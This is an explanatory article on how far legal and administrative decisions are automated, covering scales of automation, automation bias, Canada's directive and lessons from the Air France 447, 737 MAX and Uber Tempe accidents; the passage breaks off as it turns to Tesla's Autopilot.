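# Levels of automation in legal decisions, and whether a human must keep the final say

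## What does it mean for a person to have the final say over an automated decision?

An automated decision is a ruling about a person or a dispute that software makes or helps to make. Courts and public agencies use such software to work out benefits, estimate who will reoffend, summarise evidence and draft judgments, and many promise that a human stays in charge. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) commits the judges of England and Wales to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Canada's directive on automated decisions, which *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) quotes, includes the criterion that a human must make the final decision. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said in a speech that appears in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong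 to judges* that a human decides and signs.

The final say is the legal authority to settle a case, including the power to reject anything a machine proposes. Most of the difficulty arises because a person can hold that authority without ever using it.

### Courts and agencies

A judicial decision settles a dispute between two sides. A court or tribunal that is independent of both hears them, applies the law and gives reasons. An administrative decision comes from an agency that applies rules to a particular person, as when a tax office sets a bill or a welfare office grants or refuses a payment. The agency runs the scheme, so it is not a neutral third party, and if the person objects, it becomes one of the two sides. Usually the person can then appeal to a court.

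The First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) involved both administrative and judicial decisions. A group of taxpayers was in dispute with HMRC, the British tax authority, over offshore trusts and tax years that began in 1999. HMRC's decisions about their tax were administrative. On appeal, Judge Christopher McNall, who answers to neither side, made a judicial decision about which documents HMRC had to look for and disclose.

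For an agency's decision, "final" is therefore relative. An official may have the last word within the agency, but a tribunal may rule on the case after that, and then a higher court. A government that promises a human final say could mean that a caseworker looks at the file before the decision letter goes out, or that a judge hears the case months later if the claimant appeals.

### Three kinds of system

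The oldest kind of automated decision system applies fixed rules. For example, a programmer turns benefit regulations into code, and the program adds up a household's income, compares the total with a limit and calculates the weekly payment. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can redo the calculation. Mistakes come from a badly coded rule, wrong facts or a case that nobody foresaw. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers such programs alongside AI in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The briefing gives the example of a welfare system that should pass a claim to a person when the income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

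A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or commit another crime. Developers find which characteristics went with which outcomes in past cases, then apply the pattern to someone new. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers consulted it when they chose between charging a suspect and offering a place on a rehabilitation programme. A risk score is harder for a reviewer to check than a benefit calculation, because there is no correct answer at the time of the decision. Even afterwards, one person's conduct cannot prove that "moderate" was the wrong label.

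The newest kind is the language model, software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text on request. Judge McNall used AI to summarise the documents in the *Evans* case. According to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, he treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and kept the AI out of his legal research. He thought the case suited the experiment because he was deciding it on paper. In Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he says he had heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

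Some errors in generated text are harder to spot than others. Chandrachud described an Indian trial court that relied on four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist, and a tribunal whose orders cited real judgments but attributed invented passages to them. He said anyone can catch the first kind of mistake in half a minute by looking up the citation, but no casual check will catch the second. Omissions are even harder to spot, because a judge who wants to know what a summary has left out has to go back to the documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

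### Approving, watching, hearing appeals

A person can have the final say over any of these systems in several ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. A refusal letter, for example, stays in the queue until a caseworker releases it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a causal definition, under which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. The paper compares this role to a gate.

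A human on the loop watches a machine make decisions and may step in. For example, a program might grant and refuse claims all day while a supervisor follows the results on a screen and can stop any of them before the evening's post. Baum and Laux call her a switch. They regard the step from "the machine acts if you approve" to "the machine acts unless you object in time" as a change of kind, though the numbered scales of automation treat it as just one more level. Their reason is that silence now lets a decision go out instead of holding it back. When an overworked caseworker must approve everything, cases pile up, but when an overworked supervisor has only a veto, decisions go out that nobody has looked at.

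An appeal usually comes after the decision has taken effect, and the decision stands until the person affected complains. That person, rather than the institution, therefore has to find the error, and perhaps also realise that a machine was involved, which the EDPS notes people do not always know. An appeal court may have more authority than any caseworker or supervisor, but it hears only the cases that somebody brings. It also fits awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme. Their category for late review, in which someone goes through the logs every week and adjusts the system, changes only future decisions, whereas an appeal court acts just as late but reopens the individual case.

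The remaining term is human out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines this for aircraft and spacecraft as a system acting independently, though a person may have given it some guidance at the start. In law, a person may still have the final say over such a system's decisions. For example, if a camera system issues speeding fines with no official involved, a judge has the final say over every fine that a driver contests.

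Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the vocabulary of loops altogether. They trace it to the engineering of remotely controlled machines, where information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to motors. A decision about a person has no such return path, they argue, and "human in the loop" has become a phrase that reassures the public without specifying what the human does. They compare it to greenwashing. This seems right as a complaint about slogans, but it applies less to Baum and Laux's definitions, which don't depend on the loop metaphor. Those definitions cannot guarantee that the person approving a decision is paying attention, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that a compulsory signature counts as "in the loop" however routine it has become. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise ranks case-by-case approval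 as the strongest form of control and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

### Authority and influence

A judge might find a machine-written draft ruling in every file on her list and sign them all. The law treats each ruling as hers, and no draft takes effect without her, so she has full formal authority. But if she would have signed whatever was in the file, she has very little influence, because automatic approval would have produced the same results.

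Suppose one judge signs every draft she is given, whether or not it is correct. A colleague reads each file, reaches her own view, and signs only if the draft matches it. If every draft in a month is correct, the two judges will have identical records. The colleague would have stopped a bad draft, but the record can't show this unless some of the drafts were bad. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a supervisor who watches and deliberately doesn't intervene. She changes nothing, but she would have stopped a defective decision.

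A reviewer can have authority over a decision but little influence on it for psychological reasons, the best known of which is automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on its lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a judge whose software flags contradictions between witnesses may stop looking for them when it flags none. The EDPS links the bias to the expertise that people attribute to the system, especially when the material is specialised and they feel unqualified to disagree. It concludes in its briefing that if an official accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of how it is formally classified. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

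In the EDPS briefing's example, police officers in Durham kept the final decision and frequently followed HART's recommendation. The briefing calls this a classic case of automation bias, but following the tool frequently isn't enough to show bias, because officers who agreed with it after careful thought would have done the same.

The same briefing describes a clearer case from Poland, which hardly needs a psychological explanation. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories based on factors such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. An adviser in such an office could see that the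 algorithm had put someone in the wrong category and still leave them there.

A person can also lose influence over a decision earlier, through what they get to see. As a test, Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the reviewer could have formed the same judgment by independent means. They think a judge with a reoffending score passes, because she weighs the score alongside her own legal reasoning and her impressions of the case. Judges are supposed to do this, but whether they do is a question of fact. A judge who knows a long file only through a machine's summary would find it harder to pass.

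Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. As quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), he took full personal responsibility for the text and explained that he already knew the answer, so he could recognise an acceptable one. A judge who asks ChatGPT because she does not know the answer is just as responsible for the text but has much less to check it against.

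A recommendation is a machine's score, proposed outcome or draft ruling that a person is meant to consider before deciding. An override is that person's decision to depart from the recommendation. Nominal review is formally in place but seldom changes a wrong outcome. In effective review, the person finds and corrects a substantial share of the machine's errors and introduces fewer new errors than they correct.

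The number of overrides does not show whether review is effective or merely nominal. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers who reject a wrong draft always replace it with the right result. A reviewer who signs everything leaves 50 errors. A second reviewer overrides 40 drafts, of which 35 were wrong and 5 were right, so she leaves 20 errors. A third also overrides 40, but only 4 of them were wrong. She corrects those 4 but replaces 36 correct drafts with wrong decisions, leaving 82 errors. The second and third reviewers both override 4 percent of drafts, so both appear to exercise independent judgment.

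Experiments and case records can show, at least in part, whether people check the machine's output and whether decisions improve when they do.

Evidence of that kind cannot settle whether a person should decide even if their checking adds nothing. Chandrachud's case for human judges would hold even if a machine never made a mistake. He said a judgment is an exercise of public power by someone who has taken an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable through appeals. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) likewise point out in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers might want a person to work alongside an algorithm in a range of roles, each of which raises its own problems for regulators. But a person included for the sake of accountability can weaken it. Wilson and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and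 then avoid responsibility for the harm.

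## How are degrees of automation graded, and what grades exist for legal decisions?

A level of automation is a grade on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. Engineers built the first scales for robots and aircraft, and carmakers and lawyers later wrote their own. Nearly all of them run from no machine involvement to no human involvement, but they measure different things. Some grade what the software can do, some grade who does which part of the work, and Canada's grades how much a decision could affect people.

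### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978, MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation while studying how operators control undersea robots. The version most people now use comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

At level 1 the person makes and carries out every decision without help from the computer. At level 2 the computer lists all the options, at level 3 it cuts the list to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 up, the person has no chance to stop it. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it reports only when its program calls for a report. At level 10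 it decides everything and ignores the person.

A human in the loop therefore has a place up to level 5, and a human on the loop is at level 6. Legal decisions fit the top of the scale awkwardly. An engineer's scale can reasonably stop at the action, because an aircraft can't undo a turn it has already made. But an agency can withdraw a letter and a tribunal can set it aside, so a judge may still have the final say even at level 10.

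The ten levels deal mainly with choosing an action, but much of the work comes before that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can give each stage its own level. A smoke alarm automates the first two stages and leaves the other two to whoever hears it, while an electric drill automates only the last. Averaging the four stages would give both devices a middling grade and hide the difference between them.

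Official guidance soon included levels of automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists them in a table from high to low.

### The driving levels

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, grades the automation of cars on six levels. Smith (2014), a member of the committee responsible for the levels, listed their names in *SAE defines six levels of driving automation*. The definitions depend on two terms. The operating domain is the set of conditions a system's makers designed it for, such as certain roads or times of day. The fallback is what happens, and who takes over, when the system fails or leaves that domain. The table below follows the SAE definitions that Eliot (2020) quotes in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*.

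| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver, who supervises the system | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready to take over | Limited |
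| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most because the task of watching for trouble passes from the driver to the system. At both levels the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. At level 2 the driver must still watch the road and correct the system, while at level 3 she may look away, provided that she can take over when the system alerts her.

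A level 2 system can miss a hazard without giving any warning and still be working as its makers described, because the driver is supposed to catch the mistake. Drivers have sometimes failed to do so, with fatal results. A level 3 system must also detect when it is about to leave its operating domain and alert the driver early enough for someone who was reading a book to understand what is going on.

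Agencies face the same step from level 2 to level 3. If officers must check every draft decision, the arrangement resembles level 2. If they open only the files that the software refers to them, it resembles level 3 and works only if the software refers the right ones. The EDPS gives an example of the second arrangement, in which a welfare system refers a claim when income records conflict with the claimant's declaration. The system will catch a wrong record that disagrees with the declaration, but not a mistake that appears in both. An agency can also take this step without changing its software, if a manager tells staff, perhaps during a backlog, to stop opening files that have not been referred.

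### Scales for legal work

Eliot adapted the driving levels into a seven-level scale for legal reasoning, as other writers have done for surgical robots. Level 0 is work on paper, and level 1 covers word processing, spreadsheets and online document stores. Level 2 covers searches in ordinary language and software that predicts how cases will end. Level 3 covers systems that do some legal reasoning but are not autonomous. At level 4 the software reasons unaided within one area of law, which is Eliot's version of an operating domain. At level 5 it does so across all of law. Level 6 is superhuman legal reasoning, which he includes for completeness and says may never exist.

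Eliot judged in 2020 that most legal computing was at level 1, several years before Judge McNall had software that could summarise the documents in a tax appeal. The scale has held up better than that estimate, but it measures only what the software can do. A claimant or litigant would also want to know how much of the decision the court leaves to it. A court with weaker software could give up more of the decision than a court with stronger software. For example, one court might use a level 4 system only to check citations, while the judges in another follow a level 2 program's predicted outcome every time.

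*AI Jurisprudence* (Datzov, 2024, revised December 2025) divides the work of American judges into AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated tiers. Datzov argues that deciding where AI may replace a judge requires this kind of detail, because the answer will differ between judicial tasks and between types of case. This seems clearly better than giving a whole court one grade, since the same judge might let software lead on a routine scheduling order but use it only for assistance, or not at all, when sentencing someone.

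AI-led and AI-automated work are harder to tell apart than their names suggest, because an outside observer might well put a judge who signs every draft in the AI-led tier.

Court software can also be ranked by how close its output comes to the ruling itself. The lowest grade is administrative work before and after the case, such as answering questions about how to file a claim or removing names from a judgment before publication. The next grade is tools that organise or retrieve existing material, including transcripts of hearings. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German expert body on AI, gives the example of Toga, an Italian program that works as an intelligent database drawing on 4,000 types of crime in Italian law.

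Summaries rank above retrieval because a summary has to leave things out, so the software begins to select what the judge will treat as relevant. The next grade is tools that add something the file did not contain, such as a claim that a witness's expression suggests a lie, or a forecast of the result. Plattform Lernende Systeme reports that in 2017 a program called CaseCruncher Alpha beat lawyers in a week-long contest to forecast how disputes over insurance claims would end, with 86.6 per cent of its forecasts correct. Answers to questions about the case in hand rank higher still, for instance whether a manufacturer is liable if the judge accepts certain facts. Draft rulings are the highest grade. A program might even offer the judge several drafts and recommend the one that an appeal court is least likely to overturn.

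This ranking is a rough guide to how much influence a tool is likely to have, but individual cases may not follow it. A transcription program ranks near the bottom, but if it drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, it can do more damage than a clumsy draft that the judge throws away.

### Canada's levels of impact

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades automated systems in federal departments from level I to level IV by their likely effect on people, and requires a human to make the final decision only at levels III and IV. In the 2023 edition, level I decisions have little or no impact, with effects that are usually reversible and brief. Level II decisions have moderate effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III decisions have high impacts that can be hard to reverse, and level IV decisions have very high impacts that are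 often irreversible and permanent.

At levels I and II, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. A level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head before it goes live, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

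The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a draft from November 2024, kept the dividing line between levels II and III and described in more detail what people do at each level. At the lower levels, they take part in quality assurance and can override the system. At the upper levels, they review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. The draft also proposed that departments be required to record overrides and use those records to find problems. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the main changes concerned transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. Anyone applying the human-decision rule will need the exact wording from the 2025 edition.

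A department finds a project's level by completing the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which produces a percentage score. The level depends on the range that score falls into. The assessment considers how long a decision's effects last, whether they can be reversed, the setting in which the system works and the risks of the data it uses. Because the level applies to the whole project, a claimant who would be evicted after a small deduction gets the same safeguards as one who would hardly notice it, unless the department accounts for more vulnerable claimants when it completes the assessment.

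The directive also defines automation broadly. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated 24 June 2025, treats a decision as partially automated when software gives the officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. The test is whether the system assists or replaces human judgment, which excludes software that only does calculations or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. A calculation can therefore fall outside the directive even if nobody reads it. The directive also doesn't apply to some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority.

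### One overpayment notice at six grades

For example, a benefit might pay £400 a month, minus 50p for every pound the claimant earns above £200 that month, with wages counted in the month they were earned. One claimant earns £450 a month, so the agency correctly pays her £275. Her employer pays her April wages late, on 1 May, and her May wages on 31 May. The agency's data therefore show earnings of £900 in May, which would entitle her to only £50. This makes the correct payment of £275 look like an overpayment of £225.

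An agency could handle this case in at least six ways.

| Grade | Who finds the facts | Who chooses the outcome | Who signs | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Officer, from payslips | Officer | Officer | Agency on review, tribunal on appeal |
| Summary | Machine, which shows the officer a monthly total | Officer | Officer | Agency on review, tribunal on appeal |
| Draft | Machine | Machine proposes, officer approves | Officer | Officer before posting, then agency or tribunal |
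| Veto | Machine | Machine, unless an officer objects within a day | Agency, with no named officer | Officer for one day, then agency or tribunal |
| Referral | Machine, or officer if the machine refers the file | Machine, or officer in referred files | Agency, or officer in referred files | Officer in referred files before posting, then agency or tribunal |
| Automatic | Machine | Machine | Agency, with no named officer | Agency or tribunal, if the claimant complains |

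An officer who works by hand sees the dates on the two payslips and sends no notice. If the system summarises the payslips for her, she sees "May earnings: £900", applies the rule correctly and signs a demand for money that the claimant doesn't owe. She chose the outcome herself, but it is wrong because the total was wrong. The same thing happens if the system drafts the notice, unless she opens the payslips before she approves it. If the system sends the notice unless she vetoes it, the notice goes out when she is too busy to check it.

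Referral may do better than any of the other automated grades. The claimant declared £450 for May but the employer's data show £900, so software that compares the two will send the file to an officer, who will then have a reason to check the payslips. A higher grade of automation doesn't have to mean a higher rate of mistakes. Referral is more automated than a summary in most senses, since the machine decides all the ordinary cases, but it is more likely to catch this error.

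If the process is fully automatic, the claimant has to find the error herself. She is well placed to do so here, because she knows when her employer paid her. She would be much less likely to spot a fault in the formula.

The scales described above would sort these six arrangements differently. On the ten-level scale, working by hand is level 1, the draft is level 5 and the veto is level 6. The summary has no obvious place, because the computer collects the facts but offers no options. Referral has no single place either, because it treats different files in different ways. On Eliot's scale, the five automated versions could all share a level, because the agency might use the same software for each. On Canada's scale, a scheme that recovers £225 in small instalments would probably rank low, while one that recovers several years of benefit at once could rank high enough to need a human decision,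 even if both ran identical programs.

### Where a single grade misleads

Suppose two agencies both describe their overpayment process as partly automated. In one, software collects the wages and works out the entitlement, and officers decide whether to demand the money. In the other, officers collect and check the payslips, and software decides whom to pursue and posts the letters. The first agency will make factual mistakes, like the £900, and an officer can catch them only if she has the payslips. The second will have better facts, but it may pursue people whom a sensible officer would have let off, so it needs someone with the authority to waive a debt. Grading the four stages separately would show which safeguard each agency needs, while a single grade for the whole process would hide the difference.

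The grade can also be wrong about the stage it does cover, because it usually comes from the written procedure. *Judges-in-the-loop* describes judges who review each output and decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. A court might adopt that procedure without giving its judges time to follow it. Similarly, suppose an officer in an overpayment office must approve 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, which allows 2.4 minutes for each. If checking the payslips for one draft takes ten minutes, she can check at most 48 drafts, which leaves no time for the other 152. The written procedure puts the office at level 5, where nothing happens without approval, but for at least three-quarters of claimants it operates at level 7 or above, because the machine's choice takes effect without anyone considering whether to stop it.

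Buocz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Court*, calls this kind of drift hidden relinquishment. He expects AI to enter the courts gradually, as assistance to human judges, and warns that judges may give up the decision without anyone agreeing to it. Something similar had already happened in those Polish job centres where managers forbade advisers to change the algorithm's category. An office can also be less automated than its official grade suggests, if officers distrust a new program and redo all its calculations. In that case the office is probably not saving any money.

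Some specialists in human-computer interaction object to levels more fundamentally, because they think a single scale from human control to full automation makes designers assume that more automation must mean less human control. The overpayment case shows why this assumption is wrong. Software that fetched both payslips automatically and put the payment dates next to the £900 total would automate more of the fact-finding and also give the officer more control over the result. A designer thinking only of a single scale could easily miss that option.

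Eliot points out that people also mistakenly assume the steps between levels are equal, when the differences may be more like those on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Moving from level 4 to level 5 on the ten-level scale changes who carries out a decision, but a person still has to approve it. At level 6, a decision can be issued without approval if nobody is there to stop it.

Defenders of levels can reply that the better scales do not present the highest level as a goal. The SAE standard, as Eliot quotes it, is meant to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A designer who follows that approach picks a level for each stage and then asks how it affects the operator's workload,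 grasp of the situation, alertness and skills. This approach could well lead to the payslip software, with a high level of automation for gathering facts and a low one for choosing the outcome.

This answer defends the four-stage model well. It is a much weaker defence of a single number in a sales brochure or a ministerial statement, where most people will encounter a level of automation. Eliot hoped that his levels would help buyers compare products and see through empty claims. But he expects vendors to push for higher grades than their products deserve, and he concedes that no exact test separates one level from the next. For now, he relies on a standard of reasonableness and suggests that a standards body might one day certify the grades.

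## What happened when pilots and drivers were left to supervise the machine?

A level of automation describes what a person is supposed to do, which may differ from what people can do. Much of the evidence about what they can do comes from industrial plants, aircraft and cars, where accident investigators have reconstructed supervisors' actions to the second.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She noticed that designers who distrust operators automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks that can't be automated, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators therefore have little to do on an ordinary day but must take control when the plant is in its worst state.

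Operators who only supervise a machine get out of practice at controlling it. An operator who controls a process every day can bring it to a new level with a few small adjustments. After months of only watching, the same operator tends to overshoot and can't tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge of the process also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have learned how.

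People are also bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge drew on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who had volunteers watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but she pointed out that people can copy a number without taking it in.

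A person who takes over from the machine also has to work out what is going on. Bainbridge described operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once doesn't have that time and decides on very little information.

She argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She still wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. For slower failures, she wanted operators to practise, either on a simulator or by running the plant by hand for part of each shift. The most reliable systems might need the most training, since their operators would have the least experience of trouble.

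### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators at the BEA concluded in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the trouble began with ice crystals, which probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. About eight minutes earlier, the captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls.

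At 2:10:05 Universal Time, the autopilot disconnected because the computers were receiving inconsistent speed readings. The flight control system also switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. Within about ten seconds, he was pulling the nose up, and his colleague had called out that they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and slowed down.

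A wing loses lift and stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The stall warning started at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, the warning was just stopping and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

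The stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. It depended on readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, as the situation required, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

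The pilots noticed the disconnection immediately, so the failure was in the takeover rather than in their vigilance. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings in the previous six months, but neither had trained for it, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. No cockpit message clearly indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the engines and controls responded normally throughout. The BEA thought the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information.

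The investigators looked beyond the pilots' mistakes to the aviation industry's assumptions. The industry had expected a crew to steady the aircraft first, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. But a crew too surprised to steady the aircraft can't do the rest either, so one moment of confusion defeats every safeguard that depends on the crew. In earlier cases, pilots who lost their speed readings had also not followed the procedure, and the industry had not responded effectively.

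### The 737 MAX

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX involved software that the pilots could switch off. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 from Addis Ababa, and 157 people died.

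Pilots could cut power to the tailplane motor with two switches beside them. Boeing expected crews to treat unwanted MCAS movements as a fault they already knew and to respond within seconds. But a US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

The Lion Air crew had no way of knowing that MCAS existed. Their control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and their speed and altitude displays disagreed. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, and the aircraft dived soon afterwards. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had told airlines about the fault, and they did use the switches. By then the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tailplane by hand. They appear to have restored the power so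 that the motor could move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A different crew had met the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they found the switches and landed safely. Supervision could work, but it depended on someone in the crew having attention to spare. The crew's report of the problem was incomplete, so the next crew had to diagnose it from the beginning.

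### What aviation changed

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations after Air France 447, on subjects including pilot training, simulators and cockpit design. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. It also required airline crews to practise recovering from full stalls in simulators by 2019.

As Bainbridge had already pointed out, this kind of training can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so it is hard to surprise them. Bainbridge proposed training people in general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults.

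Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the crashes. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could act only once each time the nose rose too high. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The software changes matter at least as much as the training, because they made it less likely that a crew would have to save the aircraft from an MCAS malfunction.

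These crashes are a tiny part of aviation's record. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. In 1968–1977 the figure was one for every 350,000. Engines, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved, so the gain isn't all due to autopilots and the people supervising them. But the record does show that supervised automation is not generally a disaster. Accident reports are a poor guide to how often it works, because they seldom cover flights on which the pilots caught a fault in time.

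### Tempe, in seconds

Drivers who supervise automation have much less training than pilots and less time to intervene. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a fixed route, and Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene if necessary. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The following timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

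| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other", with no collision predicted | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", still with no collision predicted | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around her | Looking down |
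| 1.2 | System predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | System sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel |

The system had the woman in view for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking into the car's path.

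Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to notice the danger during that second, but the system didn't signal to her that the pause had begun. If braking within the set limit could no longer prevent a crash, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

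The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to respond. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. At just under 45 miles an hour, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have needed roughly 170 feet to stop. This assumes the operator could already see the pedestrian from 243 feet away. The pedestrian appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the recording suggests.

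While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Bainbridge would probably not have expected anyone to keep watching it closely.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight and risk assessment among the contributing causes. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the inward-facing camera. After the crash, it restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention as the car drove, and changed the software so that reclassifying an object no longer erased the record of its movement.

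### Tesla drivers

The Tempe operator was a paid employee instructed to keep her hands near the wheel. Tesla sold ordinary motorists Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watch.

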